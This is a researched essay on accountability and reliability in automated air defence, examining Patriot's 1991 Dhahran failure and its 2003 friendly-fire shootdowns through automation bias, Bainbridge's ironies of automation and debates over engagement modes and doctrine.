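# Accountability and reliability of safety-critical automation in aviation and defence: whether to switch it on, and how to use it

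## What the two sides disagree about

Safety-critical automation is machinery that acts without waiting for a person in tasks on which lives depend, such as identifying an object on a radar screen, holding an aircraft level or firing an interceptor. Armed forces, airlines and industrial plants have used it for decades, and it has occasionally killed people by mistake. Afterwards, one side usually argues that nobody should have switched the system on. The other argues that the system was usable and that the fault lay with the crew, their training or the operating doctrine, which is the set of standing rules on which modes are permitted, who may authorise action and what crews train to do.

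One night in March 2003, the crew of an American surface-to-air missile battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at a British Tornado with two people aboard, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's radar had detected the aircraft descending towards it, and its computer had opened a track, the system's record of one detected object with its position, motion and assigned identity. The computer compared the flight profile with stored criteria and labelled the track a hostile missile. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft returns a coded reply, but received no reply. A reply would have been good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft is also silent if its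 transponder is broken or the battery has not loaded its codes.

That the crew had only a minute to stop the shot raises two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether the battery should have its automation enabled at all, in this place and against these targets. That depends on how often the machine errs there compared with the people who would otherwise do the job. The second is what doctrine crews should follow if the automation is on, which depends on what they can do in the time they have. The questions are linked, because a system that would be safe only under a doctrine no army can train its crews to follow is not safe to enable. Judging that the crew should have stopped the shot settles neither question, because it leaves open whether any crew with the same training and the same minute could have done so.

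Firing and holding fire can both be mistakes. If the computer reports a friendly aircraft as a missile, that is a false alarm, and shooting at the aircraft is friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. If the computer fails to report a real missile, that is a miss. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) gave a rough estimate that a missile let through might kill thousands of people, and a shot at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten.

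Suppose p is the probability that the track is a missile, M the number of deaths if it gets through, and F the number of deaths if the crew shoot down a friendly aircraft. Holding fire leads to pM deaths on average, and firing leads to (1 − p)F if the interceptor always hits. Firing therefore leads to fewer deaths on average when p is above a threshold of F/(F + M). With M at 1,000 and F at 10, the threshold is about 1 percent, and a crew who followed this rule would shoot at tracks that were very probably friendly. M is much smaller for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and threatens the battery and perhaps a handful of soldiers. If M equals F, the threshold rises to one half. Some of the apparent disagreement about trusting computers is therefore disagreement about how many people a missile would kill.

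### Who names the track and who fires

The word "autonomous" is of little help here, since, as Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes, nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The modes on the console are more exact. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the settings of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, with those of Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne counterpart, and found them very similar. Patriot's are simpler to set out:

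| Mode | Who identifies the track | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | The operator, from location, speed, IFF and electronic emissions | The operator |
| Automatic identification | The computer, from the same data | Depends on the engagement mode |
| Semi-automatic engagement | The computer, which also ranks the threats | The operator, who must approve each shot |
| Automatic engagement | The computer | The computer, unless the operator halts it |

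Identification and firing can each be automated. Semi-automatic mode counts as human control because nothing launches without the operator's approval. But the computer has already identified the track before the operator approves the shot, and an operator with no other source of information has little basis for questioning that identification. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that people were "in the loop" when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but did not understand how the system functioned.

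In automatic mode, the operator's job becomes supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when it goes wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks the Army never absorbed how different that job is. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator could influence the engagement logic while it ran.

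Hawley's other complaint about the automatic mode was brittleness, a sharp loss of performance in situations that the designers did not foresee. One of the contractor's engineers told him where the mode's logic came from: Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s, built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and far more cluttered air, where mistakes of identity are much likelier. The logic suited Safeguard's surroundings, and the Army moved it into others. (Crews can be brittle as well. Hawley thinks that training by rote drill makes them so, in the same sense as the software.)

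Automation bias is a human weakness, the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to miss what the automation does not report, without using other available evidence. Kahn and her co-authors divide it into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no cue came. A crew makes an error of commission if it fires on a mistaken label without looking at the track's history, and an error of omission if it overlooks an incoming missile because the display stayed blank.

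### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why having a person supervise a brittle machine is a much weaker remedy than it looks. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. In her account, designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These include the hardest ones, noticing that the automatic system has failed and taking over from it.

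Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator changes a process with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level; an inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings about the target. Someone who has spent months watching an automatic controller may have come to perform like an inexperienced operator. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people retain what they use and learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm has to act on minimal information. Operators have to take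 over when something unusual has gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than average from a person who has had less practice.

Bainbridge also argues that people are poor at monitoring automation. She cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Her deepest objection is that checking a computer's decisions as it makes them is "an impossible task" for a person, because the plant installed the computer to decide faster than a person can, on more variables and by more exact criteria. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, using the judgement that the computer was meant to improve upon.

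She did not conclude that people should abandon automation. She suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period each shift or practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training has to teach general strategies. Systems that rarely need a person may therefore need the most spending on training, whereas buyers usually justify them by saying they need less. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. Where failures develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She based her argument on other people's studies and gave no rate at which supervisors fail, but it does mean that anyone who offers "a human will be watching"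 as a safeguard has to show that it works.

### Four answers

One answer is to leave the automatic mode off. The Army advised crews to do that when it fielded Patriot in 1984, and Hawley's early studies supported the advice for use against ordinary aircraft. The best argument for it is that the machine will fail in situations nobody anticipated (brittleness), and the person beside it is badly placed to notice (Bainbridge). Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents extends this argument to other systems. According to the theory, tightly coupled systems need central control because small faults spread quickly, while complex systems need local control because only people on the spot can understand the faults. No organisation can fully have both, so some accidents are unavoidable. The drawback of leaving the automatic mode off is that some missiles arrive too fast for people to deal with.

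That drawback leads others to enable the automation only for some targets or conditions. Hawley accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step, whereas aircraft usually leave more time and present more ambiguity. A rule of "automatic for ballistic missiles, human decision for aircraft" accepts the risk of automation where automation helps most. This approach is probably the most attractive of the four in principle. Its weakness is that the computer classifies the tracks. Both friendly aircraft that Patriot units destroyed in 2003 were labelled as missiles, so requiring a human decision for aircraft would have protected neither unless someone had first doubted the label.

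Hawley would keep the system but change the training and the authority over it. In the Armed Forces Journal article *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he traced the crews' errors to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before. He asked for operators who truly make the engagement decision, and for crews with the expertise to make it, by which he meant the ability to think critically about an unfolding situation. He estimates that even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work to reach. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres suggest that this approach can work, since they run hazardous technology with very few accidents by deferring to experienced people and staying wary. The main question is whether a missile battery can do the same. By 2017 even Hawley, the approach's best-informed advocate, was writing that he no longer knew what "adequately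 trained" meant for this kind of supervision, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect such supervision to be reliable.

Others argue that crews should rely on the automation more, because people do worse. Their strongest case is the saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive at once that operators who insist on approving each shot will let some through. Hawley calls this under-trust and considers it as serious an error as over-trust. Bainbridge reports a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work. Official American thinking has moved towards greater reliance on automation. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor, and accepts that the speed of war may require complete autonomy, according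 to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But the fact that people are too slow does not show that the machine is right, and a fast system with a high rate of false alarms will quickly kill friendly forces. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also challenges the premise that people do worse, arguing that the variability that makes them look unreliable also lets them cope with situations that procedures and machines can't handle, so removing it removes a safeguard as well as a source of error.

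All four answers assume the machine has already been delivered. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, places the decisive moment much earlier. It cites research on aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage, long before an operator uses the product. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concludes that the military should certify such systems before it signs the contract. That may well be right about where the money should go, but it doesn't help a commander who already has a battery in the field.

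### What the slogans leave open

"Do not trust the computer" can mean switching it off or checking what it reports, and these are rival policies. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators who distrusted the computer would put the process on manual at night unless managers were present. Patriot trainees after 2003 learned instead to question the system about a track before accepting its identity. Checking keeps the machine's speed available, but it takes time and requires evidence from another source. An operator who consults the same radar data that produced the label is mostly checking the system's calculations, not whether the data are right.

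"Trust the expert" is worse, because it does not identify the expert. If the expert is the operator, the rule assumes expertise that the operator may lack. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, quoted in Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article, found that Patriot required more operator expertise than Army training provided. If the expert is the engineer who vouches for the system, that person knows the code but may know little about how the system is used. *Machine Failing* blames this gap for a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a missile in 1991. Specialists knew of a timing fault but discounted the possibility that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. Makers also do not always vouch for their systems. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted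 a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Secretary insisted on every use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

The expert may also be a tester who objects to the system. Hawley recalls in *Machine Failing* that he tested an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against the automatic mode and "got nowhere". Events bore him out, but he writes that his field predicts very well what kinds of error a system will produce and very poorly how many or when. A commander who has to choose a mode tonight also needs to know how many errors to expect.

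## Patriot in 1991 and 2003: a missed missile and two friendly aircraft

In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The same year, a US Air Force F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery he mistook for an Iraqi one. The published evidence shows that the automatic mode launched the missiles in only one of these four incidents, the loss of the F/A-18.

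### From radar return to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station staffed by a tactical control officer and an assistant. The radar sends out pulses, and the computer plots whatever reflects them. It joins successive plots into a track and uses the track's speed and last position to predict where the object will be next. It then processes only the radar returns from a small region around that prediction, called the range gate. Finding the object inside the gate confirms the track, but if the gate is in the wrong place, the computer loses the object.

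The computer also classifies the track from its flight profile and any IFF reply, and shows the crew a symbol. The symbol leaves out the measurements behind it. As Riggs (2004) explained in *Blue On Blue*, an operator has to press a further tab to see whether the object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. (Robert Riggs was a Dallas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion during the invasion of Iraq.)

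Before a missile can launch, the engagement must also be authorised and a launcher must be at "ready". The operator authorises the engagement in semi-automatic mode, and the computer does so in automatic mode. A crew can therefore leave the computer in automatic mode and still prevent a launch by switching the launchers to standby. In either mode, according to Hawley, the crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

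A second operator adds limited protection. Tim Carey, who ran the Patriot product line at its manufacturer, Raytheon, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that in a busy battle both soldiers use the same display and confirm targets together. They can catch each other's slips, but if the computer displays the wrong symbol, both of them see the same error.

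Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which had an easier problem. In a nuclear attack, almost everything falling from the edge of space would have been hostile, and wasting an interceptor would have mattered far less than letting a warhead through. Hawley writes that Patriot's designers included the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. But Patriot's original task was to shoot at Soviet aircraft over Europe, where friendly aircraft would also be flying.

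### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The Army began adapting Patriot to short-range ballistic missiles in 1988 and first used it against them in the 1991 Gulf War. Alpha Battery, one of six around Dhahran, was protecting the air base when an Iraqi Scud hit an Army barracks. The Scud killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot fired (Los Angeles Times, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the Army's explanation against the program code and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

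GAO traced the failure to the computer's clock, which stored the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict a missile's next position, the computer had to convert that number into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, which repeats without end, as one third (0.333…) does in decimals, so the computer had to cut it off. GAO's figures imply that this made each tenth about 95 billionths of a second too short.

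That shortfall was the same at every tick, so the total error grew in proportion to running time. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour since the last restart. The range gate moves off target by the error multiplied by the missile's speed. Most of the figures below are from the GAO. The last column extrapolates linearly from an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after eight hours.

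| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100. (The distances assume a missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere, about 1,700, the gate would still have been some 575 metres out.)

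The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software from Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli measurement on 11 February, two weeks before the strike. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They wrote a correction anyway and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without specifying a number of hours, and said that new software was on its way. The software had to travel by air and road through a war zone, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

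Both a software fault and the way the Army used the system contributed to the miss. The designers had expected batteries to move every few hours to avoid detection, and over a few hours the error was harmless. The Army instead kept batteries in fixed positions, ran them around the clock and used them against targets more than twice as fast as the ones they were built for. If crews had moved the batteries every few hours, the same code would probably have tracked the Scud.

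The doctrine was also at fault, most clearly in the message of 21 February. The Israeli data showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours, and a single multiplication gives a 50 percent shift after twenty. GAO found that Army officials never used the data to do this calculation. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Army could have ordered a restart every eight hours as soon as it understood the data, and a battery would have been blind for only a few minutes a day. New software took longer to arrive, and installing it shut a battery down for an hour or two. Either remedy would have kept the gate on the target, but the crew of Alpha Battery had neither, and they had no figure from which to work out the limit themselves.

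A more cautious engagement mode would not have helped at Dhahran either. Semi-automatic mode lets an operator refuse a shot at a target the computer is tracking, but the computer was not tracking the missile.

Even with a working clock, Patriot might not have saved the barracks. The Army and Raytheon claimed success rates of up to 80 percent in 1991. GAO later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Joseph Cirincione, who investigated Patriot's performance for Congress, told CBS News in *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported between two and four intercepts out of 44. At those rates, Alpha Battery would have been able to fire but would most likely have missed.

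Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared causing a shutdown. The Project Office learned of the drift only because Israeli commanders did attach them.

### The false tracks of 2003

The 1991 war gave the Army confidence in Patriot. Hawley heard of several near misses in that war, in which the automatic mode had misidentified friendly aircraft, but nobody was hurt, and the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that for 12 years tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles, and that their skills in following everything else in the air had atrophied. Bainbridge predicted this kind of decay, but here the Army's choice of what to teach contributed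 as much as the automation did.

Patriot tests had also given warning of friendly fire, which the military calls fratricide. A 1996 Pentagon report, cited by CBS News, described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests earlier in the decade. The problem recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of them, a battery with simulated missiles would have shot down all four F-16s in a formation.

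During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It thought this design was sensible for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the 2003 war.

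Even before the invasion, Patriot screens were showing missiles that did not exist. Riggs saw this in Kuwait, where officers told him they had never seen anything like it. Once, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were focused on what appeared to be an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a report by Riggs that put the number of these false tracks in the hundreds. The computers usually corrected the mistakes themselves.

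Riggs reported from one battalion, but an Army report quoted by CBS News described spurious missile tracks at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". A battery in Jordan had seen the problem before the war. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal Army document that the Army had posted online by mistake and that Riggs quoted. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks on demand, so crews could not rehearse for them. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and at what a force may fire. The battalion he was with could still launch without asking a higher headquarters.

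### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit at 2.48 in the morning local time on 23 March, and neither crew member had time to eject. Accounts differ about the date because it was still late on 22 March by British military time.

An RAF board of inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army, with access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence's published summary lists eight contributory factors. The first is the criteria the computer used to recognise an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards a battery met them. The board thought that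 the US Army should have narrowed them to fit the missiles Iraq was known to have.

IFF then failed at both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of reply, an encrypted one (Mode 4) and a simpler unencrypted code (Mode 1). The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked his switches at the proper times, yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any challenge during its mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that the cockpit did not always display. If so, loading the Mode 1 codes might have made no difference that night, since the same failure could have stopped both replies. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but a crew unaware of the failure would not have known to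 use it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. This left the crew without a wider picture of the air around them. The board considered that such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Planners had also written the procedures for returning aircraft without allowing for the Patriot batteries' positions and the reach of their missiles.

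The crew had a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so holding fire might have been enough to prevent the shootdown. But the crew believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and their training had covered generic threats instead of the particular ones in Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. One press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced, while the board called them fully trained. Both could be true if the training prepared them poorly for the job, and another crew with the same preparation would very likely have fired too.

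An anti-radiation missile threatens mainly the battery, so the crew should have wanted much better evidence before firing than they would need against a ballistic missile. But the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence based on the computer's classification. The board found that these rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

American investigators gave a simpler explanation. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But transponders do fail, and the British list is the better explanation because it also covers why nothing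 else stopped the engagement when one did.

It is clearer who fired here than in the later F/A-18 case. The Ministry did not name the engagement mode, but it wrote that the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented this one, because a person did approve it.

### The F-16, 24 March

About a day later, a Patriot radar some 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which wrecked the radar dish and injured nobody, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003). Riggs, who was with the battery, told CBS News that everything went white and that everyone assumed they were under Iraqi mortar fire. CBS dates the incident to 25 March, but the Post and NBC News chronologies both point to the 24th.

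It is much less certain what the battery was doing. The Post wrote that it had apparently prepared to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic while sheltering from mortars, which would make this an alarming case of unattended automation. But StrategyPage gives no source, and the mortar account may come from the soldiers' mistaken first guess about the explosion. A radar can track an aircraft without a missile being launched, so the incident is weak evidence that Patriot was about to shoot down a third aircraft.

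The F-16 incident is better evidence of a mistake in the other direction. The pilot had a warning that a radar was tracking him and mistook the radar for an enemy's. Much like the crew that shot down the Tornado the night before, he had little time, believed he was under attack, and attacked his own side. Central Command called the two incidents "separate and distinct", though it was considering changes of procedure, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*.

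### The F/A-18, 2 April

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The computer could still classify a track and authorise an engagement, but no missile would leave until someone brought a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another Navy pilot were flying their F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. A battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. According to Central Command, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the operators became "increasingly confident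 that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The tactical director in the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, he meant for the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The computer had already met every other condition for firing, so when the first launcher became ready, the system fired two interceptors.

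News accounts differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post reported that it ordered a launch of two missiles. NBC News quotes the investigation as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining it. That fits Hawley's version, in which nobody gave an order to fire. Riggs's unnamed Army sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automatic launch before anyone could check the target's speed.

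The standby rule was reasonable but poorly suited to the system. It required a person to act before the computer could launch, as critics of automation would wish. The director meant the "ready" order to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode it also removed the last barrier to firing. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared them. Better training might also have prevented the mistake, but it would have had to make the difference between the modes second nature to someone who thought a missile was seconds from landing.

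White radioed that he could see the missiles. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft within ten seconds, according to what Navy officials told his father. An Army board later concluded that the command centre had enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, and the short time available supports his view.

Two other episodes suggest that crews could overrule the computer when they had time and a reason for doubt. Riggs's sources told him that at another battery, about 100 miles further south, the symbol for the second F/A-18 changed from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data and let the aircraft go. The next day, the battery that had fired at White was out of contact with the command centre when its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. It had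 authority to shoot, but its officers did not believe the display. If this account is accurate, the battery went from trusting the computer too much to barely trusting it within a day. Riggs had left the battery by then and relied on unnamed soldiers, so both accounts deserve less weight than what he saw in Kuwait.

### What put a missile on the screen

Central Command's published summary does not explain how two batteries could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the history compiled by the Army's air and missile defence command mentions that the amount of electronic equipment on the battlefield caused radars and communications to interfere with one another, and that this could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley, who worked on the Army's human-factors review, attributes the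 track to electromagnetic interference and thinks there was no object behind it. On his account, the interceptor flew to where the missile was supposed to be, switched on its seeker, and found White's aircraft nearby.

This differs from Central Command's version, in which operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. The difference affects the remedy. Better classification criteria would help if the computer misread a real aircraft, but if it tracked a phantom, even a speed check might not have helped, because a phantom can appear to move as fast as a missile.

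Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had exposed Patriot's poor performance in 1991, suspected that neighbouring batteries were interfering with each other's radars, MIT Technology Review reported. A radar measures range by timing echoes. An echo that returns after t seconds has travelled ct, where c is the speed of light, so the target is ct/2 away. If two batteries illuminate the same aircraft and one receives an echo of the other's pulse, that battery times the echo from its own pulse and puts the aircraft at the wrong range. A timing error of one microsecond shifts the range by 150 metres. If the timing mismatch between the radars changes steadily, the false target moves steadily too, and it can appear to fall as fast as a ballistic missile while the real aircraft flies at its ordinary speed.

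Postol's explanation is physically sensible and fits the reports of false tracks wherever several batteries were close together. If it is right, the second battery's report on 2 April was very weak confirmation, since nearby radars would have caused the false track. But it is his reconstruction, and no official investigation has published a finding confirming it. The RAF board could explain the Tornado's classification without a false track, from the aircraft's descent and overly broad criteria.

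Better records might have settled the matter. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working when White died, and that soldiers had long complained of breakdowns and a shortage of spares. In 2005 the Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. American commanders at Dhahran had also gone without recorders in 1991.

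### Counting the engagements

Published accounts of the 2003 war put the number of Patriot engagements at nine, eleven or twelve. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims nine intercepts in nine attempts. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. Nobody disputes that Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, and most of the disagreement is about which events to count as engagements.

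| Count | Given by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | U.S. Army, Defense Science Board | Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged |
| 11 | Hawley | Those nine, the Tornado and the F/A-18 |
| 12 | CBS News | Those eleven and the F-16, at which no Patriot fired |
| 22 | NBC News | Individual interceptors fired |
| At least 23 | Arms Control Association, from the Army's history | Iraqi missiles launched, cruise missiles included |

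The best count is that Patriot batteries fired at targets eleven times. Hawley calls all eleven ballistic missile engagements, which is imprecise because the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The figure of 22 interceptors is consistent with this count. Subtracting the one fired at the Tornado and the two fired at White's aircraft leaves 19 for nine Iraqi missiles, or about two each. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* describes the same practice, with batteries using four of the newest interceptors to destroy two missiles. NBC also cites officials who credited Patriot with at least ten of 17 missiles fired at Kuwait, which does not fit the count of nine, but the Board's later review is the safer source.

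"Nine for nine" also leaves out the missiles at which no Patriot fired. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), started from the 23 launches in the Army's history and subtracted the nine intercepts, four missiles that were out of range and one that blew up after launch. She concluded that Patriots should have intercepted the remaining nine and did not. She was right that intercepting every missile engaged is different from stopping everything that Iraq fired, but her conclusion goes too far. Several of the 23 were cruise missiles, and Patriot's assigned task in 2003 was defence against ballistic ones. The Army's history implies that at least three others were on course to land harmlessly, and the Board states that Patriots engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area they had orders to defend.

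Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the decisions to fire were mistakes. CBS's count would raise this to 25 percent, but it includes an aircraft that shot at Patriot. Neither percentage is the computer's false alarm rate, because most false tracks led to no launch and the Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The Board's public summary does not give the number of tracks the computers labelled hostile, so nobody outside the programme can work out how often that label was wrong.

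## Patriot after 2003: switch off automatic fire, or change how it is used

Patriot still has its automatic mode. After the shootdowns of 2003, an Army centre advised crews not to use it, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, and the Defense Science Board asked for more operator control. These remedies address different faults because people disagreed about what had gone wrong. A week after the loss of the F/A-18, a Senate panel asked Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Missile Defense Agency, whether human or mechanical error was to blame, and he replied, "I think it may be both," according to the Los Angeles Times.

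### The argument over causes

The RAF board that investigated the Tornado's loss listed the computer's classification criteria and the US Army's firing doctrine and training among the contributory factors. Postol, the MIT physicist, thought these findings left the software's behaviour unexplained. In a reply printed in The Register's *Patriot missile*, he compared the Tornado, which flies at about 800 feet a second, with HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that flies at about 2,000 feet a second. On these figures, the computer classified the Tornado as a missile even though it was flying at less than half a HARM's speed.

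HARM is an odd missile to use for comparison, because it was the coalition's own weapon. The board's partial answer was that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but this explains the mistake only if the criteria included objects as slow as an airliner. The board's public summary gives no speeds. Postol also doubted the transponder explanation. He inferred that the battery's data recorder had not been running, which would leave little evidence beyond the crew's word that they had challenged the Tornado properly. The board concluded that the transponder had failed, but an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault.

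Postol also argued in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that a Patriot missile should search only a limited area after launch, yet two missiles made large course corrections to reach the jets. If he is right, a narrower search might have saved Nathan White, the F/A-18's pilot, even after the battery had fired.

Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriot couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so a ban on shooting at aircraft would have let none through. But it would not have saved the two jets, because the soldiers involved believed they were dealing with missiles. Rules strict enough to save them would have had to restrict fire at apparent missiles, some of which were real.

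Joseph Cirincione, who had investigated Patriot for Congress, thought the Army should have taken the system out of service after the first shootdown until it understood the cause. That would have saved White, but it would have left troops without Patriot's protection during a missile campaign. Patriot's mistaken shots in 2003 killed three people, whereas the single Scud that hit the Dhahran barracks in 1991 killed 28.

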